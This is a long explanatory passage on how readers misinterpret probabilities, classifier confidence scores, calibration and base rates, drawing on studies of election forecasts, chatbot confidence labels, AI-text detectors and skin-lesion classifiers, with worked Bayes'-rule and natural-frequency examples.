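People who saw the probability expected a landslide, and about one in twelve took it for the vote share itself. Across all versions of the race, 8.6% of those who saw only a chance of winning gave a vote share within one point of it. Among those who saw only a vote share, 0.6% happened to give an answer that close to the matching probability.

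That is too few people to fully explain the landslide. If 8% of people answered 87 instead of 55, the average would rise by less than 3 points, but the actual average was 8 points higher than among people who saw the vote share.

During the 2016 presidential campaign, Urminsky, Shen and Nero (2018), in *High Chances and Close Margins*, showed 1,244 people either FiveThirtyEight's estimate of Hillary Clinton's chance of winning or its forecast of her vote share, and asked them to guess the other. People who saw that she had a 75% chance of winning guessed, on average, that the site's forecast of her vote share was 60.6%, when it was 52.5%. People who saw the vote share guessed that her chance of winning was 59%, when the site's estimate was 74%.

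The same errors appeared in basketball, where people are unlikely to mistake an 84% chance of winning for an 84-point lead. They also appeared with a jar of 99 red and green marbles, for which the researchers could calculate exact answers. If 14 of 20 marbles drawn from the jar are red, with each marble put back before the next draw, there is a 96% chance that most of the marbles in the jar are red, and the expected lead for red is 36 marbles. People who saw the chance overestimated the lead, even though accurate answers earned them money.

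Most of the error therefore seems to come from converting one quantity into the other. A reader can know that 87% is a chance of winning and still not know how narrow a lead it implies. The conversion is difficult partly because it depends on the standard deviation, which displays often omit. Westwood and colleagues showed some participants a margin of error of 2 points either way, but it did not match their 87%, because a margin that small would make a candidate forecast to get 55% of the vote almost certain to win. The participants' estimates were the same with or without it.

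Showing a vote share instead of a probability would only replace one error with another. The forecaster Nate Silver objected that participants in the study by Westwood and colleagues were underconfident, and Gelman could not see where the paper showed this. The results support Silver on the chance of winning, since people who saw an 87% chance put it at 70%. But they also overestimated how much the candidate would win by.

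Researchers disagree about whether such forecasts keep voters at home. In a game that charged participants a dollar to vote, Westwood and colleagues found that an advantage of 20 points over even odds reduced voting by 3.4%. The effect remained after they excluded people who misremembered the forecast, so it does not depend on mistaking a probability for a vote share. Urminsky and colleagues, however, found no significant effect on people's intention to vote.

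### Confidence taken as a sign of checking

A confidence score on a chatbot's answer is even harder to interpret, because the answer can contain many statements and cite several sources. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI weekly or daily. In one-hour remote interviews in March 2025, the participants looked at mock-ups of a conversation about a medicine's side effects and discussed what marks such as "85%" and "high confidence" meant. One researcher sorted their statements into themes, which the whole team then reviewed.

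All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they had different ideas of what confidence is:

- the chance that the answer is correct
- the proportion of the answer that is accurate
- how far the answer agrees with its source or sources
- a sign that the system has already checked the answer

Several participants switched between these meanings during the interview. The differences can be serious. If an answer about a medicine makes ten statements and only the dose is wrong, 90% of its statements are true, but following it could be dangerous. An answer can also match its source perfectly and still be wrong because the source is wrong. And a model can generate "85%" without looking anything up, yet one participant said she would take high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".

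Eight young people are enough to show that these readings exist, but not how common they are. The mock-ups may also have suggested some of the readings. One mock-up used "reliable sources agree" to express high confidence, and another presented the rating as coming from the quality of the sources. It is hard to call any of the readings wrong, because the mock-ups gave no single definition of confidence.

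Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 5,151 American adults each judged one chatbot answer. Answers marked as high confidence scored 3.77 out of 5 for perceived accuracy, and those marked as low confidence scored 3.62. The low mark was "30%" for some participants and a phrase or label for others. Anyone who took 30% as the chance of being correct should have expected the answer to be wrong, so the small difference suggests that many people read the marks differently or gave them little weight, though the experiment did not test which.

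### One prediction and a model's record

A confidence score applies to one prediction, while accuracy is the share of a model's predictions that are correct. Suppose a well-calibrated classifier makes 100 predictions, 50 with a confidence of 98% and 50 with a confidence of 62%. It gets 49 of the first group and 31 of the second right, so its accuracy is 80%. A user who applies the 80% to every prediction will trust the 62% predictions too much. A user who mistakes the 62% beside one prediction for the classifier's accuracy will think the classifier is much worse than it is.

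Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, tested how people respond when they see both kinds of number. They asked 1,224 American crowdworkers to read profiles of people at speed-dating events and predict whether each would want to see their date again. In each of 40 rounds, participants answered, saw a model's prediction, and answered again. The researchers varied three things:

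- **Stated accuracy.** Participants read that the model had been right on 60% or 90% of earlier cases.
- **Confidence.** The scores were all between 0.5 and 0.8, or all between 0.8 and 1.
- **Observed accuracy.** After 20 rounds, participants learned that the model had been right in 55% or 95% of them.

The display explained each confidence score as the model's estimate of the chance that its prediction was correct. In the first 20 rounds, among participants whose model was right 55% of the time, high confidence raised their own estimates of that chance by 7.2 percentage points, while high stated accuracy raised them by 2.7. Stated accuracy had a reliable effect on how often people switched to the model's answer and confidence did not, but the estimated effects were almost the same size (0.17 standard deviations for stated accuracy and 0.15 for confidence). This part of the experiment is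 therefore weak evidence that people follow stated accuracy more than confidence.

Once participants knew the model's record, those whose model had been right 95% of the time switched to its answers more often than those whose model had been right 55% of the time, by 0.75 standard deviations. The model's confidence in a prediction still raised their estimates that it was correct, but had no detectable effect on switching. Nizri and colleagues summarise the study as finding that confidence had minimal impact on trust, which fits how often people switched but not their estimates of correctness.

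Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people regard accuracy as a fact and confidence as an estimate. They worry that participants relied too heavily on a record of 20 cases. That worry is reasonable, because a model that gets 11 of 20 right could easily have a long-run accuracy anywhere from about 34% to 74%. But participants sometimes had good reason to ignore the confidence scores. They had just learned the model's record, and a model that is right 55% of the time but never reports a confidence below 80% is badly miscalibrated.

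The experiment shows how people weigh the two numbers, but not whether they confuse them. Each participant saw only high scores or only low ones, so nobody could use the scores to separate a model's stronger predictions from its weaker ones, which is their main purpose.

Later studies also find modest effects. In *Why not both?* (2023), participants' trust rose by 3.7% when the model's confidence was high and by 5% when they were confident in their own answer. In *Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms*, the 130 participants performed better with a calibrated model than with one that was highly confident whether or not it was right. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) found in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* that familiar analogies helped people understand a system's accuracy but did not necessarily help them decide when to rely on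 it.

### A scale that starts at zero

Even a number that the screen calls "confidence" in one prediction may not be the probability of the predicted label. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 Hungarian high-school students look for osteoarthritis in 50 X-rays of knees. In one of two sessions, the students also saw a classifier's label, a heatmap and a confidence score. If p is the classifier's probability of osteoarthritis,

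displayed confidence = |2p − 1|

The displayed percentage measures how far p is from 0.5, rescaled to run from 0% to 100%. To recover the probability of the predicted label, a reader has to add 100 to the percentage and divide by two.

| Probability of osteoarthritis (p) | Predicted label | Displayed confidence | Probability of that label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | No osteoarthritis | 80% | 90% |
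| 0.40 | No osteoarthritis | 20% | 60% |
| 0.50 | (at the threshold) | 0% | 50% |
| 0.60 | Osteoarthritis | 20% | 60% |
| 0.75 | Osteoarthritis | 50% | 75% |
| 0.90 | Osteoarthritis | 80% | 90% |

Misreading the scale is most dangerous at the low end. A student who sees "osteoarthritis" and "20%" could conclude that the label is probably wrong and choose the opposite, although the classifier favours osteoarthritis by 60 to 40. A displayed 50% looks like even odds but means odds of three to one. A displayed 80% means a probability of 90%, so the same misreading is off by only 10 points.

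Baltay and colleagues did not ask the students what they took the number to mean, so we don't know whether any of them made this mistake. As they say, the score is not the probability that the prediction is correct. Converting the score back to a probability gives the chance that the prediction is correct only if the classifier is calibrated. The scale does have a rationale, since 0% is a natural score when a classifier gives two labels equal probability.

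### An unsure model or people who disagree

A radiologist and two trainees graded the same 50 X-rays and judged 23 of them too ambiguous to count as healthy or diseased. For such an image, a probability of 60% could mean that the classifier may well be wrong, or that experts would disagree about the right answer.

Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, show that researchers who work on language models use the same number in both ways. Some read it as model confidence and test its calibration, by checking how often the model's labels are correct. Others read it as human label variation, the extent to which people choose different labels for the same input. They test whether the model's probability f(k; x) for a label k matches the share of people who would give that label to the input x:

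P(a person chooses k | x) = f(k; x), for every label k

A classifier might rate an online comment as 60% likely to be hateful. If all of 100 readers would call the comment hateful because of a slur that was missing from the classifier's training data, the remaining 40% reflects that gap in the data, and a moderator can settle the matter by reading the comment. If only 60 of the 100 would call it hateful, the probability matches the split among readers exactly. Another moderator's opinion wouldn't resolve that disagreement, so the platform needs a policy on what to do when readers disagree.

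A model that accurately predicts how people's answers split can seem underconfident if researchers read its probabilities as the chance that its label is correct. Suppose its probabilities match the split exactly, and researchers test it on comments that people split 60 to 40. If they count the majority answer as correct, the model is right every time with a confidence of only 60%, so its calibration error is 0.4. If they instead compare each label with the answer of one randomly chosen person, the same model is perfectly calibrated.

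Researchers often explain calibration by saying that an event with a probability of 70% should happen 70% of the time. Baan and colleagues point out that this is ambiguous, because the "event" could be the model getting the label right or a person choosing that label. Their examples come from research papers, so they are evidence of ambiguity among specialists and not of what ordinary users believe.

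Baan and colleagues consider it necessary to convey both human disagreement and the model's risk of error, but doubt that one number can do both. Most language classifiers are trained on a single label per text, which doesn't teach them to represent uncertainty about whether they are correct. The researchers recommend using the predicted probabilities for human disagreement and estimating the risk of error separately, for instance with a second model trained to predict the first one's mistakes.

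That would require several people's answers for each text, and a way to tell real disagreement from careless labelling. It would also raise the reference-class problem again, for people instead of cases. An even split may come from two groups that each agree among themselves, so "50% of people" would mean little to a reader who did not know whom the researchers had asked.

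## Base rates and natural frequencies

Even someone who knows that a percentage is a probability can mistake what it is the probability of. Suppose a college tests an AI-text detector and finds that it flags 90% of AI-written essays. That 90% is the chance that the detector flags an essay if AI wrote it. When the detector flags a student's essay, a teacher may mistake the 90% for the chance that AI wrote the essay, which is what the teacher needs to know.

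A detector's sensitivity, also known as recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of AI-written essays that it flags. Its precision, which doctors call the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged essays that AI wrote. Unlike sensitivity, precision depends on how often the detector flags human essays (the false-positive rate) and how common AI-written essays are (the base rate).

Bayes' rule combines the three. Say that AI wrote 10% of the essays, and that the detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the human ones (all invented figures):

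P(AI | flag) = P(AI) × P(flag | AI) / [P(AI) × P(flag | AI) + P(human) × P(flag | human)]

= 0.10 × 0.90 / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.09 / 0.135 = 0.67

The top line is the share of all essays that are both AI-written and flagged, and the bottom line is the share of all essays that are flagged. At a college where AI wrote only 2% of the essays, the same calculation gives 0.018 / 0.067, or 27%. The detector's error rates are the same as before, but almost three-quarters of its flags now fall on students who wrote their own work.

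People often ignore the base rate when they judge a probability, a mistake known as base-rate neglect. In 1978, Casscells and colleagues told 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard's teaching hospitals about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test with a false-positive rate of 5%, then asked how likely it is that someone who tests positive has the disease. The answer is about 2%, if the test catches every case. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* (Johnson and Tubau, 2015) reports that 18% of the group got it right and 45% answered 95%.

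### The same essays as counts

The arithmetic becomes much easier if we imagine 1,000 essays and count them:

| | 10% AI-written | 2% AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays | 100 | 20 |
| AI-written essays flagged | 90 | 18 |
| Human essays | 900 | 980 |
| Human essays flagged | 45 | 49 |
| All flagged essays | 135 | 67 |
| Share of flags that are right | 90 of 135 (67%) | 18 of 67 (27%) |

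These counts are natural frequencies, which means they come from one imagined population and keep its base rate. A reader needs only the 90 correct flags and the 45 false ones. She can ignore the base rate because the sizes of those two groups already reflect it.

Not every count works this way. "The detector flags 90 of every 100 AI-written essays and 5 of every 100 human ones" contains only whole numbers, but the two groups are now the same size and the base rate has disappeared. Anyone who compares 90 with 5 will think that 95% of flags are right. (Restating a single probability as "67 in 100" adds no base rate either.)

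Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, imagine an old doctor in a society without writing. She has seen 1,000 people, 10 of whom had a certain disease. Eight of those 10 had a particular symptom, and so did 95 of the other 990. When a new patient has the symptom, she needs to remember only the 8 and the 95 to work out that his chance of having the disease is 8 in 103, or 7.8%. A medical student who learned the same facts from a textbook, as a base rate of 1%, a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 9.6%, would probably find the calculation harder.

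### How much natural frequencies help

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage tested the idea on 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' rule. Each student solved 15 problems twice, a week apart, once with probabilities and once with natural frequencies. An answer counted as correct only if it matched Bayes' rule to within rounding and the student's written working showed a valid method.

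The researchers also varied how much calculation each problem required. A standard problem gave the base rate, the sensitivity and the false-positive rate. A short problem gave only the two figures needed for the last step. In the essay example, these would be the number of essays that were both AI-written and flagged, and the total number flagged.

| Problem | Correct with probabilities | Correct with natural frequencies |
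|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16% | 46% |
| Short | 28% | 50% |

The written working also shows how people go wrong. Applied to the essay example, the three main mistakes would give these answers:

| Method | Chance that AI wrote a flagged essay |
|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 67% |
| Multiply the base rate by the sensitivity | 9% |
| Give the sensitivity as the answer | 90% |
| Subtract the false-positive rate from the sensitivity | 85% |

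The most common mistake was to multiply the base rate by the sensitivity, which leaves out the false alarms. Because this calculation uses the base rate, "base-rate neglect" is too narrow a name for the errors people make on these problems. The second most common mistake was to give the sensitivity as the answer. Researchers make a similar mistake when they take a p-value of 1% to mean that there is a 1% chance that the null hypothesis is true.

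Natural frequencies also help doctors. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) found that physicians answered correctly 46% of the time on four diagnostic problems stated in natural frequencies.

Across the literature, the success rates are lower. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, report the main result of a 2017 meta-analysis by the psychologists Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs: on average, 4% of people solve such problems with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. Natural frequencies raise the success rate sixfold, but about three-quarters of people still get the wrong answer. In *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, from an earlier stage of the project, McDowell and Jacobs (2016) analysed 90 effects from 30 papers. The advantage of natural frequencies was smaller when the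 probability and frequency versions both came with a diagram, and when both used the short form of the problem.

The benefit of natural frequencies also depends on the reader. In a study of 342 college students, Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy frequency and Bayesian reasoning*, found that natural frequencies helped mainly those who were already good with numbers. They may therefore be less useful for people who struggle with percentages.

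### Turning counts back into percentages

Weber and colleagues wanted to know what the unsuccessful three-quarters were doing. They gave 180 students at the University of Regensburg, most of whom were training to teach mathematics, two problems each and had them write down their calculations. One problem used probabilities and the other natural frequencies. In one of the frequency problems, 10 of 100,000 people are addicted to heroin. All 10 have fresh needle pricks, and so do 190 of the people who are not addicted. The students had to find the proportion of people with needle pricks who are addicted, which is 10 of 200, or 5%.

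Faced with a problem in natural frequencies, 49% of the students converted the counts into probabilities and used those. Only 18% made the opposite conversion when the problem was in probabilities, although the text mentioned a sample of people that would have made it easy. The format that the students calculated in mattered more than the format on the page:

| Format of the problem | Format of the calculation | Correct |
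|---|---|---|
| Natural frequencies | Natural frequencies | 61% |
| Probabilities | Natural frequencies | 53% |
| Probabilities | Probabilities | 13% |
| Natural frequencies | Probabilities | 9% |

Weber and colleagues blame habit. German schools teach probability almost entirely with fractions and percentages, and people who have practised one method tend to keep using it even when an easier one is available. Students may also feel that counting is not proper mathematics.

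The students chose their own method, however, so those who used counts may simply have understood the problem better. We can't tell from the study how the others would have done if required to use counts. The format on the page still seems to matter, since 51% of students calculated with counts when the problem supplied them and only 18% did so otherwise. But 39% of those who were given counts and used them still got the answer wrong.

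The simplest approach is for a classifier's display to do the last step of the calculation for the reader. A detector's report could read "of 135 essays flagged at colleges like yours, AI wrote 90". The full set of counts is useful to readers who have to supply their own base rate.

### Why the format works

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage offer two explanations. The first is that calculating with natural frequencies takes fewer steps and uses whole numbers. The second is evolutionary. Humans and other animals have always encountered events one at a time and could count them, whereas percentages became common only in the nineteenth century. On this view, concluding from tests with percentages that people cannot reason about probability is like typing Roman numerals into a pocket calculator and concluding that it can't multiply. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby went further and proposed that people evolved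 a specialised mechanism that takes frequencies as input. In one of their experiments, 72% of people solved a version of the Harvard problem written in counts.

The rival explanation, the nested-sets account, is that natural frequencies help because they make it obvious which groups lie inside which. The 90 flagged essays are part of the 100 that AI wrote, and those are part of the 1,000. If this is right, anything else that made this nesting clear should help just as much, even without counts.

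Counts that do not share a population, such as "90 of every 100" and "5 of every 100", are hardly better than percentages. This result refutes the idea that any whole numbers will help, but it is not decisive against Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, who never held that idea and predicted the result themselves.

Other findings favour the nested-sets account. Johnson and Tubau review studies which suggest that neither using whole numbers nor describing many people instead of one is what matters. The two accounts also differ over mental effort. If people process frequencies automatically, differences in how they think should have little effect, but if they have to work out the sets, those differences should matter. Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer report in *Ecological rationality or nested sets?* that individual differences in cognitive processing predict performance. Chapman and Liu's result about numeracy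 is consistent with this, although someone who processed the counts automatically would still have to do the arithmetic.

The dispute matters somewhat in practice because only the nested-sets account implies that a clear diagram could replace the counts, though the two sides otherwise recommend much the same thing. Johnson and Tubau suggest setting aside the evolutionary claims, since both sides agree that natural frequencies clarify the groups and simplify the arithmetic.

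Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, focus instead on how people become good at these problems. They point out that training improves performance with both natural frequencies and probabilities, and that mathematically trained people can do well even with probabilities, though their own evidence for this is still in preparation. They see natural frequencies as a support for beginners and one of several tools people can learn to use.

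### When natural frequencies mislead

The sharpest criticism comes from Pighin, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Natural frequencies do not foster public understanding of medical test results*. A 2009 study had reported that about half of a sample of the general public, including older people and people with poor numeracy, could interpret medical test results given as natural frequencies, but it counted every answer below 5% as correct. In one of its problems, 15 of 10,000 unborn children have Down syndrome. A test is positive for 12 of those 15 and for 799 of the others, so the right answer is 12 of the 811 who test positive, or about 1.5%. Someone who just repeated "15 out of 10,000" from the first line of the problem would also have been marked correct, because that is below 5%.

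Pighin and colleagues repeated the study with 160 Americans and scored the answers in three ways:

| Scoring | Down syndrome: frequencies | Down syndrome: percentages | Diabetes: frequencies | Diabetes: percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any answer below 5% | 62% | 15% | 60% | 17% |
| Within a tenth of the right answer | 7% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| Exactly right | 2% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

The benefit all but disappears under the stricter rules. In both problems, 28% of the people who saw frequencies just repeated the base rate.

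A rough idea of the chance may be enough for a patient, so Pighin and colleagues also checked whether people could tell when it was high. They asked another 104 people about a more accurate test, for which 15 of 25 positive results meant Down syndrome, a chance of 60%. Only 20% of those who saw frequencies put the chance above one half, compared with 71% of those who saw percentages. This was mainly because 44% of the frequency group again repeated the base rate, 15 in 10,000, and so concluded that the child almost certainly did not have the condition.

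This is a serious problem for natural frequencies, but it is only a weak reason to prefer percentages. Only 6% of the percentage group gave the correct answer. The most common mistake, which 37% of that group made, was to subtract the false-positive rate from the sensitivity. For a test this accurate, the subtraction gives nearly 100%, which happens to be on the correct side of 50%. In the earlier problem it gives 72%, when the correct answer is 1.5%. People who misread natural frequencies tend to answer near the base rate, which is too low, while people who misread percentages tend to answer near the sensitivity, which is usually too high. Which mistake does more harm depends on the test and the population.

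Pighin and colleagues also doubt that patients want an answer about groups. They quote a novel by Max Frisch in which a man reassures a woman that only 3–10% of snake bites are fatal. She replies that this would be fine if she had a hundred daughters, but she has one. As with rain forecasts, a frequency usually has to refer to a group, which is hard to make relevant to someone worried about a single case.

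### Readers who know machine learning

Some people studying machine learning also make these mistakes. Mike and Hazzan (2022), in *Base rate neglect in computer science education*, adapted the Harvard problem for people taking introductory machine-learning courses. In their version, 1 photograph in 1,000 shows a lion, and an algorithm recognises every lion but also labels 5% of other animals as lions. The learners chose from seven options for the chance that a photograph labelled as a lion shows one. Of the 98 learners in the first phase, 39% chose the correct answer of about 2%, and 32% chose 95%.

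In the second phase, 153 other learners answered the lion question and a similar one about diseased tomato plants, in which the algorithm wrongly flags "5 out of 100 healthy bushes":

| Group | Lions (percentages): correct | Tomatoes (counts): correct |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates in computing, engineering and data science | 62% | 69% |
| Researchers in social science and digital humanities | 51% | 65% |
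| High-school computer science teachers | 26% | 24% |
| All | 50% | 58% |

The counts made no significant difference in any of the groups. But the tomato question doesn't really use natural frequencies. It gives a false-positive rate of 5 in 100 healthy bushes and a disease rate of 1 in 1,000 bushes, so the reader still has to convert both to a common population. A version in natural frequencies would say that of 1,000 bushes, 1 is diseased and flagged, and about 50 healthy ones are flagged too. The experiment is therefore good evidence that learners misjudge classifiers, but weak evidence about whether natural frequencies help. Mistakes about precision are easy to make, and the article's discussion of the medical version contains one. It gives precision as 50/(50 + 1), which is the share of positive results that are wrong.

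The terms for different kinds of error also confuse people. Beauxis-Aussalet, van Doorn and Hardman, in *Supporting End-User Understanding of Classification Errors*, watched 18 people choose between classifiers and settings. Six worked in machine learning, six were mainly mathematicians, and six had no background in either. Twelve, including some of the machine-learning practitioners, had trouble with terms such as "false positive". Ten confused the direction of the errors, for instance by mixing up false positives and false negatives.

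Some people also misread the true-positive rate as precision. The name is confusing because "positive" here describes the classifier's output, while the rate is a share of the cases that really are positive. Some participants made this mistake when reading ROC curves, which plot the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate but don't show how many cases each class contains. Participants did better with bar charts showing the number of cases of each kind, although only six people used each display.

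In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021) tried to help readers by showing the base rate separately from the evidence. Like the model of the radiologists' beliefs, their method uses the odds form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies the starting odds by the strength of the evidence.

In the essay example, the starting odds that AI wrote an essay are 1 to 9. A flag is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18 times as likely for an AI-written essay as for a human-written one, so the odds after a flag are 18 to 9, or 2 to 1, which is again a probability of 67%. The logarithm of 18 is the weight of evidence. It is the same at the college where AI wrote 2% of the essays, and only the starting odds differ (1 to 49).

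Ten machine-learning practitioners with 1 to 20 years of experience tried the tool. Seven struggled with base rates, which the field calls prior class probabilities. They spent about a third of the tutorial on that topic, and most still ignored the base rates or used them wrongly. Yet they correctly answered later questions to which the base rates were relevant. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest that they may have absorbed the information indirectly from the class probabilities on the screen, without grasping the concept.

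### Counting the base rate twice

A teacher who has learned about base rates may make the opposite mistake and count the base rate twice. Suppose the detector shows a probability instead of a flag, calibrated on essays like her students', 10% of which were written by AI. It gives one essay a probability of 0.67. Remembering that AI-written essays are rare, she multiplies the odds of 2 to 1 by the base-rate odds of 1 to 9, gets 2 to 9, and concludes that the chance is only 18%.

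She has used the base rate twice. The detector is calibrated, so AI wrote 67% of the essays in that population that score 0.67. That could not be true if the score did not already reflect how rare AI-written essays are, so the correct probability is the 0.67 on the screen.

So a reader has to know whether a percentage is a sensitivity or a calibrated probability. Sensitivity is measured on essays whose authorship the testers already knew, so it does not include the base rate, and the reader must supply one. A calibrated probability comes from a mixture of essays and already includes that mixture's base rate. A teacher could easily see both on the same website. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues note that many interpretability tools do not show the base rate, which makes it harder to tell whether a number includes it.

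### When the base rate changes

The number on the screen does need correcting if the classifier moves to a population with a different base rate. The correction takes out the old base rate and puts in the new one:

new odds = old odds × (odds of the new base rate / odds of the old base rate)

Take a detector that engineers calibrated on a collection that was half AI-written and half human. It gives an essay 0.9, which is odds of 9 to 1. A school uses it where AI wrote 5% of the essays. The old base-rate odds are 1 and the new ones are 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053, so

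new odds = 9 × 0.053 = 0.47, and the new probability = 0.47 / 1.47 = 0.32.

Counts give the same result. Suppose the engineers' collection had 1,000 AI-written essays and 1,000 human ones, and that 90 of the AI-written essays and 10 of the human ones scored 0.9. At the same rates, if 2,000 essays from the school include 100 AI-written and 1,900 human ones, 9 of the AI-written essays and 19 of the human ones would score 0.9. So 9 of the 28 essays with that score, or 32%, would be AI-written.

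| Base rate where the detector is used | What a score of 0.9 means there |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 69% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 2% | 16% |

A teacher at this school who takes the 0.9 at face value neglects the base rate, as the Harvard doctors did. How much she should correct it depends on both the base rate in the engineers' data and the one at her school, and she may be unable to find out either.

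Artificially balanced datasets make the problem worse. Mike and Hazzan give the example of a classifier tested on 500 cats and 500 dogs. It labels 480 of the cats and 25 of the dogs as cats, so 480 of its 505 "cat" labels are right, a precision of 95%. If only 1 picture in 100 showed a cat, it would correctly label 96 cats and mislabel 495 dogs in 10,000 pictures, a precision of 16%. Some participants in the study by Beauxis-Aussalet and colleagues asked whether the proportions in the test data would be the same in actual use.

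The formula assumes that only the mix of classes has changed. Both AI-written and human essays at the new school must get each score as often as their counterparts in the engineers' collection did. (In symbols, P(score | class) stays the same while P(class) changes.) This assumption can fail for either class. Students may use a newer chatbot whose prose the detector rarely recognises, or they may write in a more formulaic style than the people in the collection. If the formulaic style doubled the number of human essays with a score of 0.9 from 19 to 38, the chance that AI wrote an essay with that score would be 9 in 47, or 19%, and adjusting for the base rate would not reveal the change. To detect it, the school would need a sample of its own essays whose authorship it knew for certain.

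## Showing one prediction as a count out of 100

People can misread a percentage even when it includes the right base rate. A common proposal is to restate it as a count, called a simple frequency, so that "72%" becomes "72 in 100". This looks like the natural frequencies in the essay example, which save the reader a calculation by dividing a whole population into groups. But a simple frequency only restates one number, so it doesn't save the reader any calculation.

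Researchers have sometimes used the term "natural frequencies" for simple frequencies as well. In 2011 a Cochrane review, a systematic summary of medical studies, concluded that people understood natural frequencies better than probabilities. In the same year a trial by Woloshin and Schwartz concluded that natural frequencies were not the best format for describing what a treatment does. *What are natural frequencies?* (Gigerenzer, 2011) explains that the findings don't conflict, because the trial had compared percentages such as 2% with simple frequencies such as 20 in 1,000, which are no easier to calculate with.

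According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, nearly 3,000 American adults in that trial read tables about drugs in one of five formats: two kinds of count, percentages, or percentages with either kind of count. They then answered 18 questions. Average scores were around 13 to 14, so the format made little difference.

If writing a classifier's prediction as "72 in 100" helps readers, it probably does so by giving them information that "72%" leaves out. That could be which cases the number describes, or how many of those cases anyone has looked at.

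### Which cases, and how many

Johnson and Tubau point out that researchers often confuse two separate choices. One is whether to write a number as a count or a percentage, and the other is whether to describe a single event or a set of them. For a mole with a calibrated score of 0.72 for "benign", this gives four possible sentences:

| | Percentage | Count |
|---|---|---|
| One mole | There is a 72% chance that this mole is benign | The chances that this mole is benign are 72 in 100 |
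| A set of moles | 72% of moles with this score are benign | 72 of every 100 moles with this score are benign |

Only the sentences in the bottom row specify a reference class, and the percentage does so as clearly as the count. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for designers of patient decision aids, likewise allows both "10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes" and "10% of those with pre-diabetes". It advises against "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%", which doesn't specify whose chance it is.

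Many experiments compare the top left of this table with the bottom right. If people do better with the count, that may be because it refers to a group of cases.

Sample size is harder to convey with a percentage alone. Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation*, illustrate the problem with rule learning, in which an algorithm searches data for if-then rules. Each rule comes with a confidence, the share of matching cases in which it holds, and a support, which indicates how much of the data it rests on. In their example, two rules predict that a film will get a good rating:

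| Conditions | Confidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Released in 2006, in English | 80% | 10% |
| Released in 2006, directed by John Smith | 90% | 1% |

Suppose the data contain 1,000 films and support means the share of films that match a rule's conditions. Then 80 of 100 English-language films had good ratings, and so did 9 of John Smith's 10. With so few films, the long-run rate for Smith's could plausibly be from about 60% to 98%, compared with 71% to 87% for English-language films. An algorithm that tries thousands of rules will also find some that held for 9 of 10 films by luck.

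Psychologists have found that people give too much weight to the strength of evidence, here the 90%, and too little to its amount. Even psychologists who knew statistics did this. Kliegr and colleagues therefore suggest replacing the percentages with the number of matching films and the number the rule got right. Their review applies findings from psychology to rule learning, and they did not test the new wording on anyone.

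The suggestion works only with real counts. A decision tree has them, because every leaf contains a known number of cases. A neural network's 0.72 comes from a formula, and rewriting it as "72 in 100" can lead readers to think, wrongly, that somebody examined 100 similar moles. To give a real count, engineers would have to find the labelled test cases with scores close to 0.72 and report how many were benign. Cao and colleagues had an average of only five test images per bin, so a real count might have been "4 of 5".

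### Four displays for the same lesions

The study by Cao and colleagues is the main evidence that counts help people use a classifier's confidence. They recruited 50 people, mostly students, by newsletter and mailing list. The participants had an average age of 26, and none had medical training. They learned five warning signs of skin cancer and then judged 15 lesions, 3 of them melanomas. For each lesion, they answered "benign" or "cancer" and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then saw the network's label and answered again, but never learned whether their answers or the network's labels were correct.

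Each participant saw one of four displays: the label alone, or the label with the raw confidence ("82"), the recalibrated confidence ("72"), or a sentence of counts based on the recalibrated confidence. In 375 answers, half of the total, the participant had at first disagreed with the network. The researchers tested whether people in these cases switched more often when the network's confidence was high.

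| Display | Initial disagreements | Link between confidence and switching | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 76 | None found (p = 0.62) | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Raw percentage | 91 | None found (p = 0.97) | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Recalibrated percentage | 105 | None found (p = 0.80) | 14 of 23 (61%) |
| Counts | 103 | Positive (p < 0.001) | 12 of 21 (57%) |

Only the people who saw counts switched more often when the network was more confident. They switched to wrong advice about as often as everyone else, and the differences in the last column could easily be due to chance.

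The choice of lesions explains much of the apparent inconsistency between these two results. The network was wrong about three lesions, with raw confidences of 94, 82 and 64. Nearly all participants had already made the same mistake as the network on the third, so its advice could mislead few of them. Of the 86 times a participant could have switched from a right answer to a wrong one, 80 involved the lesions at 94 and 82. No display of confidence can protect people from errors that the network makes confidently. A reader who took the confidence seriously had little reason to resist advice at 94, and recalibration lowered that number only to 85.

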